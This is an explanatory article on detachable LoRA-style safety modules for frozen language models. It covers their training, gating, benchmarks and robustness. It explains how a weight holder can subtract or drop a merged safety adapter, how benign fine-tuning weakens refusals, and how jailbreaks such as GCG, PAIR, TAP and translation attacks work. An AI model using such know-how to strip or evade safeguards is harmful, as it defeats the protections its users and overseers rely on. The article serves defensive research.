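# Safety as a plug-in module for a frozen language model, and what the design does to robustness

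## What a plug-in safety module is

A plug-in safety module is a small set of extra parameters that a developer attaches to a finished language model to make it refuse harmful requests more reliably. Engineers call the underlying model frozen because its own parameters, its weights, don't change. A small module can make a frozen model refuse far more harmful requests than it did before, but whoever controls the weights can remove the module and restore the old behaviour.

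In a Peking University experiment, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*) trained a module on about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse), each paired with a safe reply. They attached it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly downloadable chat model with about seven billion parameters. On a test set of other jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers fell from 40.05% to 7.80%. The model's score on competition mathematics fell from 71.2 to 70.2. Deleting the module restores the original model, including its 40.05% rate of unsafe answers on that test set.

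### Weight matrices and the low-rank update

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A layer transforms that vector largely by multiplying it by weight matrices. A matrix W turns an input x into Wx. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. For each example, an algorithm calculates which small change to each entry of W would make the desired reply more probable, then applies it. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in every matrix, so it produces a complete new copy of the model.

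Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and learning only a correction to it. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and the correction has this form:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when r changes. At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins as an exact copy of its base.

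The two matrices have fewer entries than the full weight matrix because they are thin. A 4096 × 4096 weight matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, for a total of 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.78% of the full matrix. At rank 1, the total is 8,192.

The easiest case to picture is rank 1, where B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The correction then adds α(a·x)b to the layer's output, so it measures how far the input x points along a and adds b in proportion. A rank-16 adapter makes sixteen such measurements at once. This might produce refusals if a picks up some sign of a harmful request and b pushes the model towards declining. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, whose full dimension is 12,288, though they were adapting it to ordinary language tasks, not to safety.

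### Merging, and undoing it

A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and add its contribution each time the model runs, or merge it by computing W' once and storing it in place of W. The merged matrix has the same shape as W, so the merged model runs no slower than the original.

Merging looks permanent, but it is ordinary addition, and anyone who has the adapter can subtract it:

$$W = W' - \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

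Hu and colleagues present this as a convenience, since an operator can subtract one task's adapter and add another's with little extra memory. The same subtraction removes a safety module, apart from small rounding errors. Anyone who has the original W can skip the subtraction and load W instead. If the module was built on a public model, anyone can download W. Someone with both W and W' can also recover the module itself, because the difference between them is the update. Someone who has only W' needs another method, such as further fine-tuning.

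Reversal is even more straightforward with an unmerged adapter. *SafeRI* (2026), a design for models that process images as well as text, multiplies the update by a coefficient. When that coefficient is zero, the model's next-token probabilities are exactly those of the frozen base.

### Other forms of module

LoRA adapters dominate this field, but other detachable add-ons exist:

- Residual adapters are small extra layers inside or alongside the frozen ones. They do not fold easily into the weights, and in a test by Hu and colleagues they slowed GPT-2 medium by 20.7% to 30.3% on short single inputs.
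- Representation fine-tuning, the subject of *ReFT* (2024), edits the vectors that pass between layers, at chosen layers and word positions, with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.
- Learned prompts are trained vectors placed in front of the user's text; the one that Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, built for Llama-2-7B adds 0.003% to the parameter count.
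- Rank-one weight patches use the LoRA formula with r = 1, and a developer may calculate the two vectors from the model's activations instead of training them.
- Side networks run next to the frozen model and read its internal vectors. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, blend such a network's next-word scores with the model's own.

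Arif and colleagues report that a learned prompt achieves safety gains comparable to LoRA's with about 200 times fewer parameters. They acknowledge that adapters can achieve larger absolute gains, because adapters change the model's internal computation while a learned prompt changes only its input.

### Why developers want the separation

The most obvious reason to freeze the model and train a small module is to save storage. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each adaptation from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions then take up about 354 GB, including the base model they share, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

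Keeping safety in a separate module also makes it easier to update. Arif and colleagues observe that vendors often release major versions only once or twice a year, while customers find safety faults at any time, and they compare a module to the patch that a software company ships between releases. Krishna and colleagues at Apple describe two alternatives. A separate guardrail model, which screens requests and replies, can have its own update schedule, but one as large as the base model roughly doubles the computation. Safety training inside the model adds no computation at run time, but it mixes safety with everything else the model has learned, so a fix can mean retraining and redeploying the whole model. A module on a frozen base aims to combine a separate update schedule with little extra computation. If an update turns out badly, the operator can restore the previous module file or remove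 the module entirely.

The remaining reason is to preserve capability. Safety training often makes a model worse at unrelated work, which researchers call the alignment tax. In the Qwen experiment, full fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score to 60.4, while the LoRA version trained on the same safety data scored 70.2. On another open model, Mistral-7B, Mou and colleagues found that the LoRA module still lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from 56.81 to 53.36. Although freezing leaves the base weights unchanged, an always-active module can still change how the model responds to harmless requests. Some designs, including *CLEAR* (2026), therefore scale the module's strength to the estimated risk of each request.

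### Three opponents

"Robust" means little until one says what the opponent can do. Three cases matter here.

A prompt-only attacker sends text and reads the replies through a website or a programming interface. The operator runs the model and keeps the module on, so the attacker can vary only the wording of requests and the number of tries.

A fine-tuning customer uploads training examples to a provider's service and can use the resulting model but not see its weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate level of access from direct control over the parameters. In its experiments, purely benign training samples could compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models, so a customer can cause this damage without meaning any harm. *CSULoRA* (2026) points out that small low-rank updates can substantially alter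 a model's refusals. A low-rank update can therefore weaken refusal as well as strengthen it.

A weight holder has the files. This person can read, edit, retrain or delete any part of the model, including the module.

The research literature splits along these lines. Li and colleagues leave prompt-only attacks out of their survey. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse prompt attacks and set aside those that need weights or a fine-tuning service, because these require a different experimental setup. So a low score in a jailbreak test is evidence about attackers who use prompts alone. It is not evidence that refusal survives a customer's fine-tuning run or the deletion of the module. Similarly, if a module survives one fine-tuning attack, that doesn't show it withstands clever prompts, which the test didn't include.

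### What the tests measure

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a specified judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. A lower ASR is safer, but a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero, so ASR should be paired with other tests. Over-refusal tests count how often a model refuses harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests. Capability tests check whether it can still do mathematics, write code or answer exam questions.

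A result from Mou and colleagues shows why all three are needed. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data alone cut its ASR on jailbreaks from 18.30% to 0.05%, but it also cut its MMLU score from 54.48 to 9.34, well below the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The researchers read the outputs of models trained this way and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions, which count as wrong answers on an exam.

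Four test sets recur in work on safety modules:

| Test set | What it holds | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests, stated plainly | ASR, often after an attack has rewritten the request |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests with a standard judging procedure | ASR |
| WildJailbreak | Synthetic prompts, plain and adversarial, both harmful and harmless | ASR, and also training data |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that look harmful, with truly harmful ones for contrast | Over-refusal |

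Ranking methods by attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers can be misleading, because the choice of judge alone can change the ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 AdvBench requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. The attack's ASR was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that had a written scoring guide. Many of the supposed successes didn't answer the request. In 31 of 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. The language-model judge was not always stricter than the classifier. For an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, the ASR was 37.3% with the language-model judge and 0% with the classifier. *CASCADE Against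 Jailbreaks* (2026) concludes that no judging strategy clearly agrees best with human judgement.

The number of attempts matters too. Many studies count a request as broken if any one of K attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ninety attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues saw something like this in Llama 2, which gave no harmful answers to the 50 plain requests in the main test. When they repeated each request 100 times with identical wording, the same language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though some of the output was incoherent. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds the system prompt and the chat template to the settings that can change the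 attack success rate.

Two results on safety modules show how nearly equal attack success rates (ASRs) can be hard to compare. *CLEAR* reports an ASR of 0.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its module attached, and Mou and colleagues report 0.45% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with theirs. The first figure comes from HarmBench and the second from WildJailbreak, which *CLEAR* used as training data. The base models also differ, and their ASRs without the modules were 32.3% and 18.30%, respectively. One team always took the most probable next word, while the other sampled at random. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They argue that two ASRs are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are meaningful to compare and each ASR is a valid measurement of its quantity.

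It is safer to compare the same model with and without the module, using the same prompts, judge, and number of tries. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does something similar when it compares each attack success rate (ASR) with the rate of unsafe answers to the same prompts before any attack. Even then, if training teaches a model to refuse in words that aren't on a phrase-matching judge's list, the judge will count those refusals as successful attacks.

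## Training a small adapter to refuse harmful requests

Most safety modules begin with refusal training. A developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with the reply the model should give. The developer then trains a LoRA adapter on these pairs using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes those replies more probable.

### The recipe

Mou and colleagues took their pairs from SafeEdit, a public dataset whose training set has 4,050 jailbreak prompts. The prompts cover nine kinds of harm, such as illegal activity and invasion of privacy, and use fifteen jailbreak techniques. GPT-4 wrote the safe replies, and SafeEdit's makers used a classifier to find any unsafe ones and corrected them by hand. The replies can be much cruder. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used a dataset in which every reply consists of the thought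 "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal.

The developer puts each pair into the chat format that the model expects, attaches the matrices A and B to some or all of the weight matrices, and locks everything else. For a prompt x and a safe reply y made of T tokens (words or word fragments), training minimises this loss:

$$L(A,B) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; W+\tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)$$

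The loss is summed over only the tokens of the reply, so the model reads the harmful prompt but isn't trained to produce it. A token of the safe reply adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

The training algorithm works out G, the change in loss for a small change in each entry of the combined matrix, and passes it on to the adapter only:

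$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G$$

Because B starts at zero, the first training step changes only B. Later steps change both A and B, and W stays frozen throughout. Training runs are short. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses typical settings of rank 8, α = 32 and three or four passes through the data for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When training ends, the developer saves A and B to a file, which is the module.

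This loss doesn't reward the model for answering harmless questions, so a model trained only on refusals could lower its loss by refusing everything. Developers usually guard against this by mixing in ordinary questions with helpful answers, but Mou and colleagues left these out when they trained their adapters.

### The adapter against full fine-tuning

Their main experiment compares adapters with full fine-tuning on the same 4,000 or so safety examples, and with full fine-tuning on those examples plus 12,000 general ones. It also compares refusal training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a safe and an unsafe reply to each prompt. These are the results for two of the models:

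| Model and training | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Refusal training, all weights | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Same, with general data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| DPO, all weights | 15.95 | 69.98 | 66.4 | 80.55 |
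| DPO, LoRA | 29.40 | 70.20 | 71.6 | 81.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| Refusal training, all weights | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| Same, with general data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| DPO, all weights | 6.45 | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.40 |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.15 | 54.40 | 46.2 | 67.79 |

On Qwen, full fine-tuning is much safer than the adapter, with one unsafe answer in 2,000 compared with about one in 13, but it lowers the mathematics score by nearly eleven points. On Llama, the adapter loses almost nothing in either safety or mathematics. On both models, full fine-tuning with general data added had a higher ASR and a lower mathematics score than the adapter.

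The two methods end at different levels of safety, which weakens the comparison. Full fine-tuning reduced harmful responses almost to zero, and most of its loss in mathematics performance may have come with the last few points of that reduction. Plotting safety against mathematics performance throughout each run would settle this, but the table gives only one result per method.

The collapse of Llama's MMLU score looks much more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of knowledge. The scoring rule accepted an answer only if it began with the right option letter, so it marked down both refusals and correct answers that opened with an explanation. The fully fine-tuned Llama could still write code almost as well as before (66.28 against 68.63). With DPO on all weights, its mathematics score didn't change, while its MMLU score fell to 11.83. If so, the adapter's advantage on MMLU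 is largely that it preserved the way the model answers, which matters to users but is different from preserving what the model knows.

On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the adapter cut the ASR from 29.55% to 6.10%, but the model's mathematics score fell from 74.8 to 71.0, a larger drop than on the 7B model. The 14B model also got its best result at rank 16 rather than the default rank 8.

### Preference training and repeated patching

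DPO trains on a comparison. With y⁺ for the safe reply, y⁻ for the unsafe one and p₀ for the original model, the standard loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ squashes its input to a number between 0 and 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one. The safe reply doesn't have to become likely in absolute terms.

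DPO with a LoRA adapter gave weak protection. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell only to 29.40% on Qwen, 11.15% on Llama and 40.00% on Mistral-7B, the last down from 56.70%. Mou and colleagues found that DPO changed the weights much less than refusal training did, which is consistent with both its weaker safety and its smaller loss of capability. The training schedule probably contributed, since DPO got one pass through the data and refusal training got three, at least in full fine-tuning.

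They also tried patching in stages, as a company might when new jailbreaks keep appearing. They split the fifteen SafeEdit techniques into three groups and trained on one group per round. Over the three rounds, Qwen's ASR fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, 21.70% and 14.55%, and Llama's fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, 5.75% and 1.50%. Llama's MMLU score stayed within a point of its starting value. Three rounds of DPO on all weights lowered Llama's ASR to 8.65% and its MMLU score from 54.48 to 44.65. The two methods differ in both the loss and the number of trainable weights, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

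Training on all fifteen techniques at once had given 7.80% and 0.45%, so training in three instalments produced a less safe result than one combined run on the same dataset. This gives vendors a reason to retrain the adapter on all the data collected so far, if they can.

### How small the adapter can be, and where it goes

Xue and Mirzasoleiman studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The alignment tax tends to be large for these models, where researchers call it the safety tax. They trained adapters on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and compared them with full fine-tuning on the same refusals. They tested safety on StrongREJECT's 310 harmful questions, and reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two sets of coding problems.

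The best 7B adapters matched or slightly beat the original model on mathematics and code but fell slightly short on science. Their safety score was about 0.03 below that of full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14B adapters were about as safe as full fine-tuning but showed a small, persistent loss of reasoning ability. These results come from the best checkpoints. One checkpoint was saved after each pass through the data, giving ten for each adapter run and five for full fine-tuning. Choosing the best checkpoint by its performance on the test questions inflates the scores of both methods, and may favor the adapters because they had twice as many checkpoints.

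Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that an adapter of rank 1 was enough. They tested ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64 on the 14B model, and reasoning declined as the rank went up, though barely between 1 and 8. Safety dropped notably between rank 4 and rank 64, yet full fine-tuning, which has no limit on rank, did better than rank 64. They suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. Another possible reason is that the adapter's output is multiplied by α/r. They report only α = 16, so this factor would fall from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64. Mou and colleagues, who report the same α, also found that very large ranks weakened the safety gain.

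The position of the adapter mattered more than its rank. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each word's vector separately. The MLP has three weight matrices: an up-projection that expands the vector, a gate that scales each component of the expanded vector, and a down-projection that compresses it again. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attached a rank-1 adapter to each matrix separately. Adapting only the up-projection worked about as well as adapting the whole MLP on mathematics and science, and better on both coding tests. Adapting only the down-projection worked noticeably worse.

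They then kept only the up-projection and attached adapters to different blocks of 16 of the model's 48 layers. Layers 17 to 32 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, close to the balance with adapters on all 48, while layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 did clearly worse. This agrees with earlier work that located safety directions mostly in the middle layers. The pair ran the ablations on one model family and say they don't know why the up-projection does best.

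### A theory of when low rank works

To explain the pattern, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a toy problem in which the whole model is one matrix W. It already performs a base task perfectly, with W = Θ_base, and must now learn a new task whose ideal matrix is Θ_ft. The inputs of the two tasks lie in orthogonal directions (at right angles to each other), apart from a little noise. The loss on the new task is

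$$L_{\text{ft}}(W) = s^2\lVert P(W-\Theta_{\text{ft}})\rVert_F^2 + \sigma^2\lVert P^{\perp}W\rVert_F^2$$

P keeps the directions that carry the new task's inputs, P^⊥ keeps all the others, and s and σ are the strengths of the signal and the noise. The first term is the error on the new task. The second is a small penalty on weights in every other direction, because noise that passes through them corrupts the output. The base task's weights are in those other directions, so full fine-tuning that runs until the loss is zero must set them to zero. This destroys the base task even though the two tasks share no directions.

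An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. It spends them first on the new task, where the gain is larger, and only the spare ones erase parts of the base task. If the new task needs rank r_ft and the adapter has Δ = r − r_ft ranks to spare, then

$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})} + o(1), \qquad \text{intdim}(M)=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

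Here C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as the noise does. The intrinsic dimension, intdim, is the matrix's total squared strength divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction, so it roughly counts the directions that matter. Three spare ranks add at most about 2.5% of C to the error when the intrinsic dimension is 118.5, but can add 19% when it is 15.5. In a simulation with an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, no rank did well on both tasks.

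The theory implies that a small adapter should work when the new skill is simple and the old one is complex. Refusal looks simple, since earlier researchers traced it to one or a few directions in a model's activations. Reasoning is plausibly complex, but the argument for that is intuitive, and the paper includes no measurement of it. Two of the theory's assumptions are also far from practice. It assumes that fine-tuning continues until it erases everything except the new skill, whereas real fine-tuning stops after a few passes, well before that point. It also assumes that the two tasks are orthogonal, so the theorem can't be evidence that safety and reasoning are orthogonal in a language model.

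The theory predicts that adapters should do worse where the ability to be preserved is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, on three tests of instruction following, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. This seems to conflict with the results of Mou and colleagues, whose adapters worked on four instruction-tuned models, but those models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and were given harder tests. The two studies therefore differ in model size, in task and in the simplicity of the ability to be preserved, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences.

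### Is the safety update orthogonal to the rest of the model?

Mou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why the adapter does so little harm. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into separate channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each channel works like a rank-1 adapter that reads along v_i and writes along u_i with strength σ_i. If the input directions that the adapter reads are orthogonal to those that the original matrix reads, the two can't interfere with each other.

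To test this, the team computed all 64 cosines between the eight strongest input directions of the update and the eight strongest of the original matrix. A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they are the same. The team recorded the largest cosine for each matrix and compared the five matrices with the highest values in each model. These values typically stayed below 0.1 for LoRA updates and were generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. A safety adapter for Llama also had lower similarity to the original weights than adapters trained on finance or code, and did less damage to general performance.

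The contrast with full fine-tuning is real, but the low figure for LoRA is less remarkable than it sounds. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional space, two random directions have a cosine of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines is about 0.04. Choosing the five highest matrices out of a couple of hundred raises the figure further. Values just under 0.1 are therefore not far from what random directions would give, and the published comparison is with full fine-tuning, not with chance. The test also covers only the eight strongest directions out of thousands, so an update can avoid those and still disturb many weaker ones on which some skill depends.

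The angles also don't show how the module behaves on a harmless question, which depends on whether the question's own vector has a component along the directions that the adapter reads. For more direct evidence, Mou and colleagues ran harmless and jailbreak prompts through the models and measured how far the internal vectors moved from those of the original model. The LoRA adapters moved them less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though the LoRA weight changes were larger in most layers.

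A direction that LoRA adds to a model can be nearly orthogonal to the original ones and still do harm. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of models' weight matrices before and after training. They found that LoRA added strong singular vectors nearly orthogonal to every original one, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never did. When they scaled the intruder dimensions down, the models recovered much of their ability to predict ordinary text and lost little on the new task, so these directions were causing much of the forgetting. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most runs, but with some choices of α and learning rate it forgot more. The tasks were code, mathematics, chat and text classification, so the result may not hold for refusal.

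Forgetting also depends on the strength of the update. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) gives a formula for the strength at which an intruder appears. Layers with updates above this predicted threshold had up to 240 times more forgetting than layers with updates below it.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA updates overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full fine-tuning updates did. If orthogonality were the cause of the good results, more of it should help, so they removed from a finished adapter everything that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weight matrix, on both the input and output sides. Safety got worse until they scaled up what remained. The trade-off then improved a little on mathematics and science, with mixed results on code. They call these results preliminary.

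*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence against the idea that safety has its own region of weight space. The team studied five Llama and Qwen models and identified the strongest directions of the weight change made by safety training. Mathematics training confined to those directions raised mathematics scores more than training confined to random ones, and harmful training confined to them made the models more harmful, so the directions amplified whatever the training taught. The team also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update along those directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than with random deletions, and mathematics scores fell faster. These results don't contradict the cosines that Mou and colleagues measured, but they count against the wider claim that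 LoRA decouples safety into a subspace of its own.

### When a safety adapter does damage

A low-rank adapter can still have unwanted side effects. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, trained LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three methods more aggressive than plain refusal training. Two of them, ReFAT and CAT, are forms of adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal vectors during training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. The third, circuit breakers, pushes the vectors that harmful requests produce away from their original values. All three methods used harmless conversations alongside the harmful requests.

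The remedy that Gu and colleagues propose is to start each adapter in a better place. They run the model on harmful requests with safe replies and record the 128 strongest directions in each layer's output, then do the same with ordinary requests. Each output direction u_i of the weight matrix then gets a score:

$$\text{score}_i = u_i^{\top}\Pi_s u_i - u_i^{\top}\Pi_u u_i$$

Π_s and Π_u are projections onto the safety and the ordinary directions, so each term is the share of u_i that lies within that set of directions. A vector that matters for both purposes scores low. The highest-scoring vectors (128 for ReFAT and CAT) become the initial A and B matrices, with their strengths set to zero so that the model starts unchanged. Training can still move these vectors, so the method guides where they start but does not strictly confine them.

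| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with | Average ASR (%) | Average utility | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 21.1 | 82.17 | 98 |
| ReFAT | 12.3 | 80.51 | 98 |
| ReFAT, selected vectors | 9.7 | 82.18 | 98 |
| CAT | 19.1 | 56.58 | 70 |
| CAT, selected vectors | 10.2 | 76.84 | 93 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.6 | 78.72 | 84 |
| Circuit breakers, selected vectors | 2.5 | 82.12 | 96 |

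CAT seriously damaged the model, lowering its grade-school mathematics score from 75.44 to 51.90. The circuit-breaker adapter, by contrast, hardly changed the scores for conversation, instruction following and mathematics. Its utility average fell almost entirely because the average includes XSTest, which measures over-refusal.

The selected vectors helped in every row, but selection explains only part of the improvement. When Gu and colleagues started CAT from randomly picked singular vectors as a control, utility still rose to 76.38, so nearly all of the recovery came from starting with the matrix's own singular vectors, whichever they were. Selection seems to have mattered more for safety, where average ASR was 15.8% with random vectors and 10.2% with selected ones. The 15.8% is doubtful, though, because the paper reports identical attack results in every column for the random vectors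 and the vectors with the largest singular values, which looks like a copying error.

Which vectors are labeled "safety-critical" also depends on the calibration data. When the team added a second set of harmful requests to that data, only 60% of the top vectors stayed the same, although the retrained adapter performed about as well.

These adapters needed more capacity than the rank-1 modules for reasoning models. With ReFAT and selected vectors, the success rate of one attack fell steadily from 25.0% at rank 8 to 8.5% at rank 128. A single direction may be enough to refuse plainly worded requests but not to resist an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

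### The attacks and the over-refusal tests

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether reasoning models decline harmful questions asked directly, without a jailbreak, and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

Mou and colleagues tested the adapter on jailbreak prompts from three sources: 2,210 from WildJailbreak, 5,000 from SALAD-Bench, and 8,652 from SG-Bench, which applies six known techniques. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge the responses. All the prompts predate the adapter, and nobody adjusted them in response to its refusals. The team describes attackers who adapt to the patched model as an open problem.

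Gu and colleagues ran harder tests. They used six attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, sampled ten replies to each request and counted an attack as successful if any reply was harmful. The attacks included GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, and PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. TAP still succeeded on 19.5% of requests against ReFAT with selected vectors. These searches are stronger than a fixed list, but the paper reports no strictly adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the module itself.

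Over-refusal got less attention than attack success rate. Mou and colleagues checked for it only by reading outputs by hand, and they report no rate for the adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman encountered it while scoring code. The standard software started the model's answer with the opening words of a solution, which made fully fine-tuned models write code they would otherwise often have refused. They removed those words, so refusals account for part of the safety tax in their coding results.

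Only Gu and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, using 100 harmless XSTest prompts. Their training data included 150 other prompts from the same set, paired with helpful answers, so ReFAT's 98% was measured on prompts similar to those the adapter was trained on.

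## Modules that switch on only for risky inputs

A LoRA adapter that is always on adds ΔWh to the output of every matrix it modifies, where h is the matrix's input and ΔW = (α/r)BA. It does this for harmful and harmless requests alike. Ah is rarely zero for harmless questions, so the adapter changes the answers to them too. *CLEAR* reports that an always-on safety adapter lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 75.06% to 66.72%. The adapter also raised the model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 2.8% to 6.4%. In *SafeRI*, an always-on adapter lowered the average score of Qwen3.5-2B, a small vision-language model, on three general image-and-text tests from 61.05 to 44.82.

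A gate is meant to avoid this cost. It scores the input x for risk, and the score sets the strength of the adapter:

$$h' = \left(W + g(x)\,\Delta W\right)h, \qquad 0 \le g(x) \le 1$$

When g = 0, each layer computes Wh, as in the frozen model. The adapter adds its full update when g = 1 and a fraction of it when g is between 0 and 1.

### Scoring the prompt before the reply begins

*CLEAR* runs the prompt through the model twice. The adapter is off during the first pass so that it can't alter the hidden states (the vectors that pass between layers), which the gate uses to set the adapter's strength. The gate combines the hidden states from three middle and late layers into one vector and feeds it to a two-layer network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. On the second pass, the model reads the prompt with the adapter scaled by that score, then writes its reply. Every adapted matrix uses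 the same score, which stays fixed for the whole reply.

The gate is small because the frozen model has already computed most of the prompt representation that the gate needs. It has 664,129 parameters on Gemma-2-2B-it and about 2.1 million on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 8 billion for Llama Guard 3, a separate guardrail model.

The gate and the adapter train together on 261,559 WildJailbreak prompts, about half of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts hide their intent, and some of the harmless ones look like jailbreaks. Two losses shape the gate:

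- A classification loss pushes the score towards 1 for harmful prompts and towards 0 for harmless ones. It gives extra weight to the disguised and misleading prompts.
- A pairwise loss compares each harmful prompt in a training batch with each harmless one, and penalises the gate unless the harmful prompt scores higher by a set margin. With a margin of 0.7, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 differ by only 0.5, so the pair incurs a penalty of 0.2. Pairs in the wrong order count most.

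The adapter is trained with an ordinary refusal loss plus a penalty on the size of ΔW. The training data contains only harmful prompts, with replies that refuse, redirect or give general safety guidance. Because there are no harmless examples to limit over-refusal, the design relies on the gate to keep the adapter off for harmless prompts. The pairwise loss seems to help. With a gate trained on the classification loss alone, Gemma had an ASR of 3.25% on HarmBench and refused 14.4% of harmless XSTest prompts. With the full set of losses, those figures fell to 0% and 9.6%.

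The side networks that Krishna and colleagues built also score the prompt first, but they never touch the model's weights or hidden states. One side network classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. Another produces its own scores for the next word, z_side, which the system blends with the frozen model's scores, z_base:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left[\lambda\, z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{side}}\right]$$

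If the classifier labels the prompt safe, λ is 1 and the frozen model generates the response alone. If it labels the prompt unsafe, λ drops to a value set by the operator, which can be as low as 0. Both side networks take the same unmodified hidden states as input, so classification and generation need only one pass of the base model. The smallest version adds less than 2% to the computation.

A classifier with access to the language model's hidden states performs better than a standalone classifier of the same size. On a test of detecting unsafe prompts, a side network of about 25 million parameters attached to Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.93, meaning that it scored a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one 93% of the time. The standalone classifier had an AUC of 0.90.

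### Scoring the reply as it unfolds

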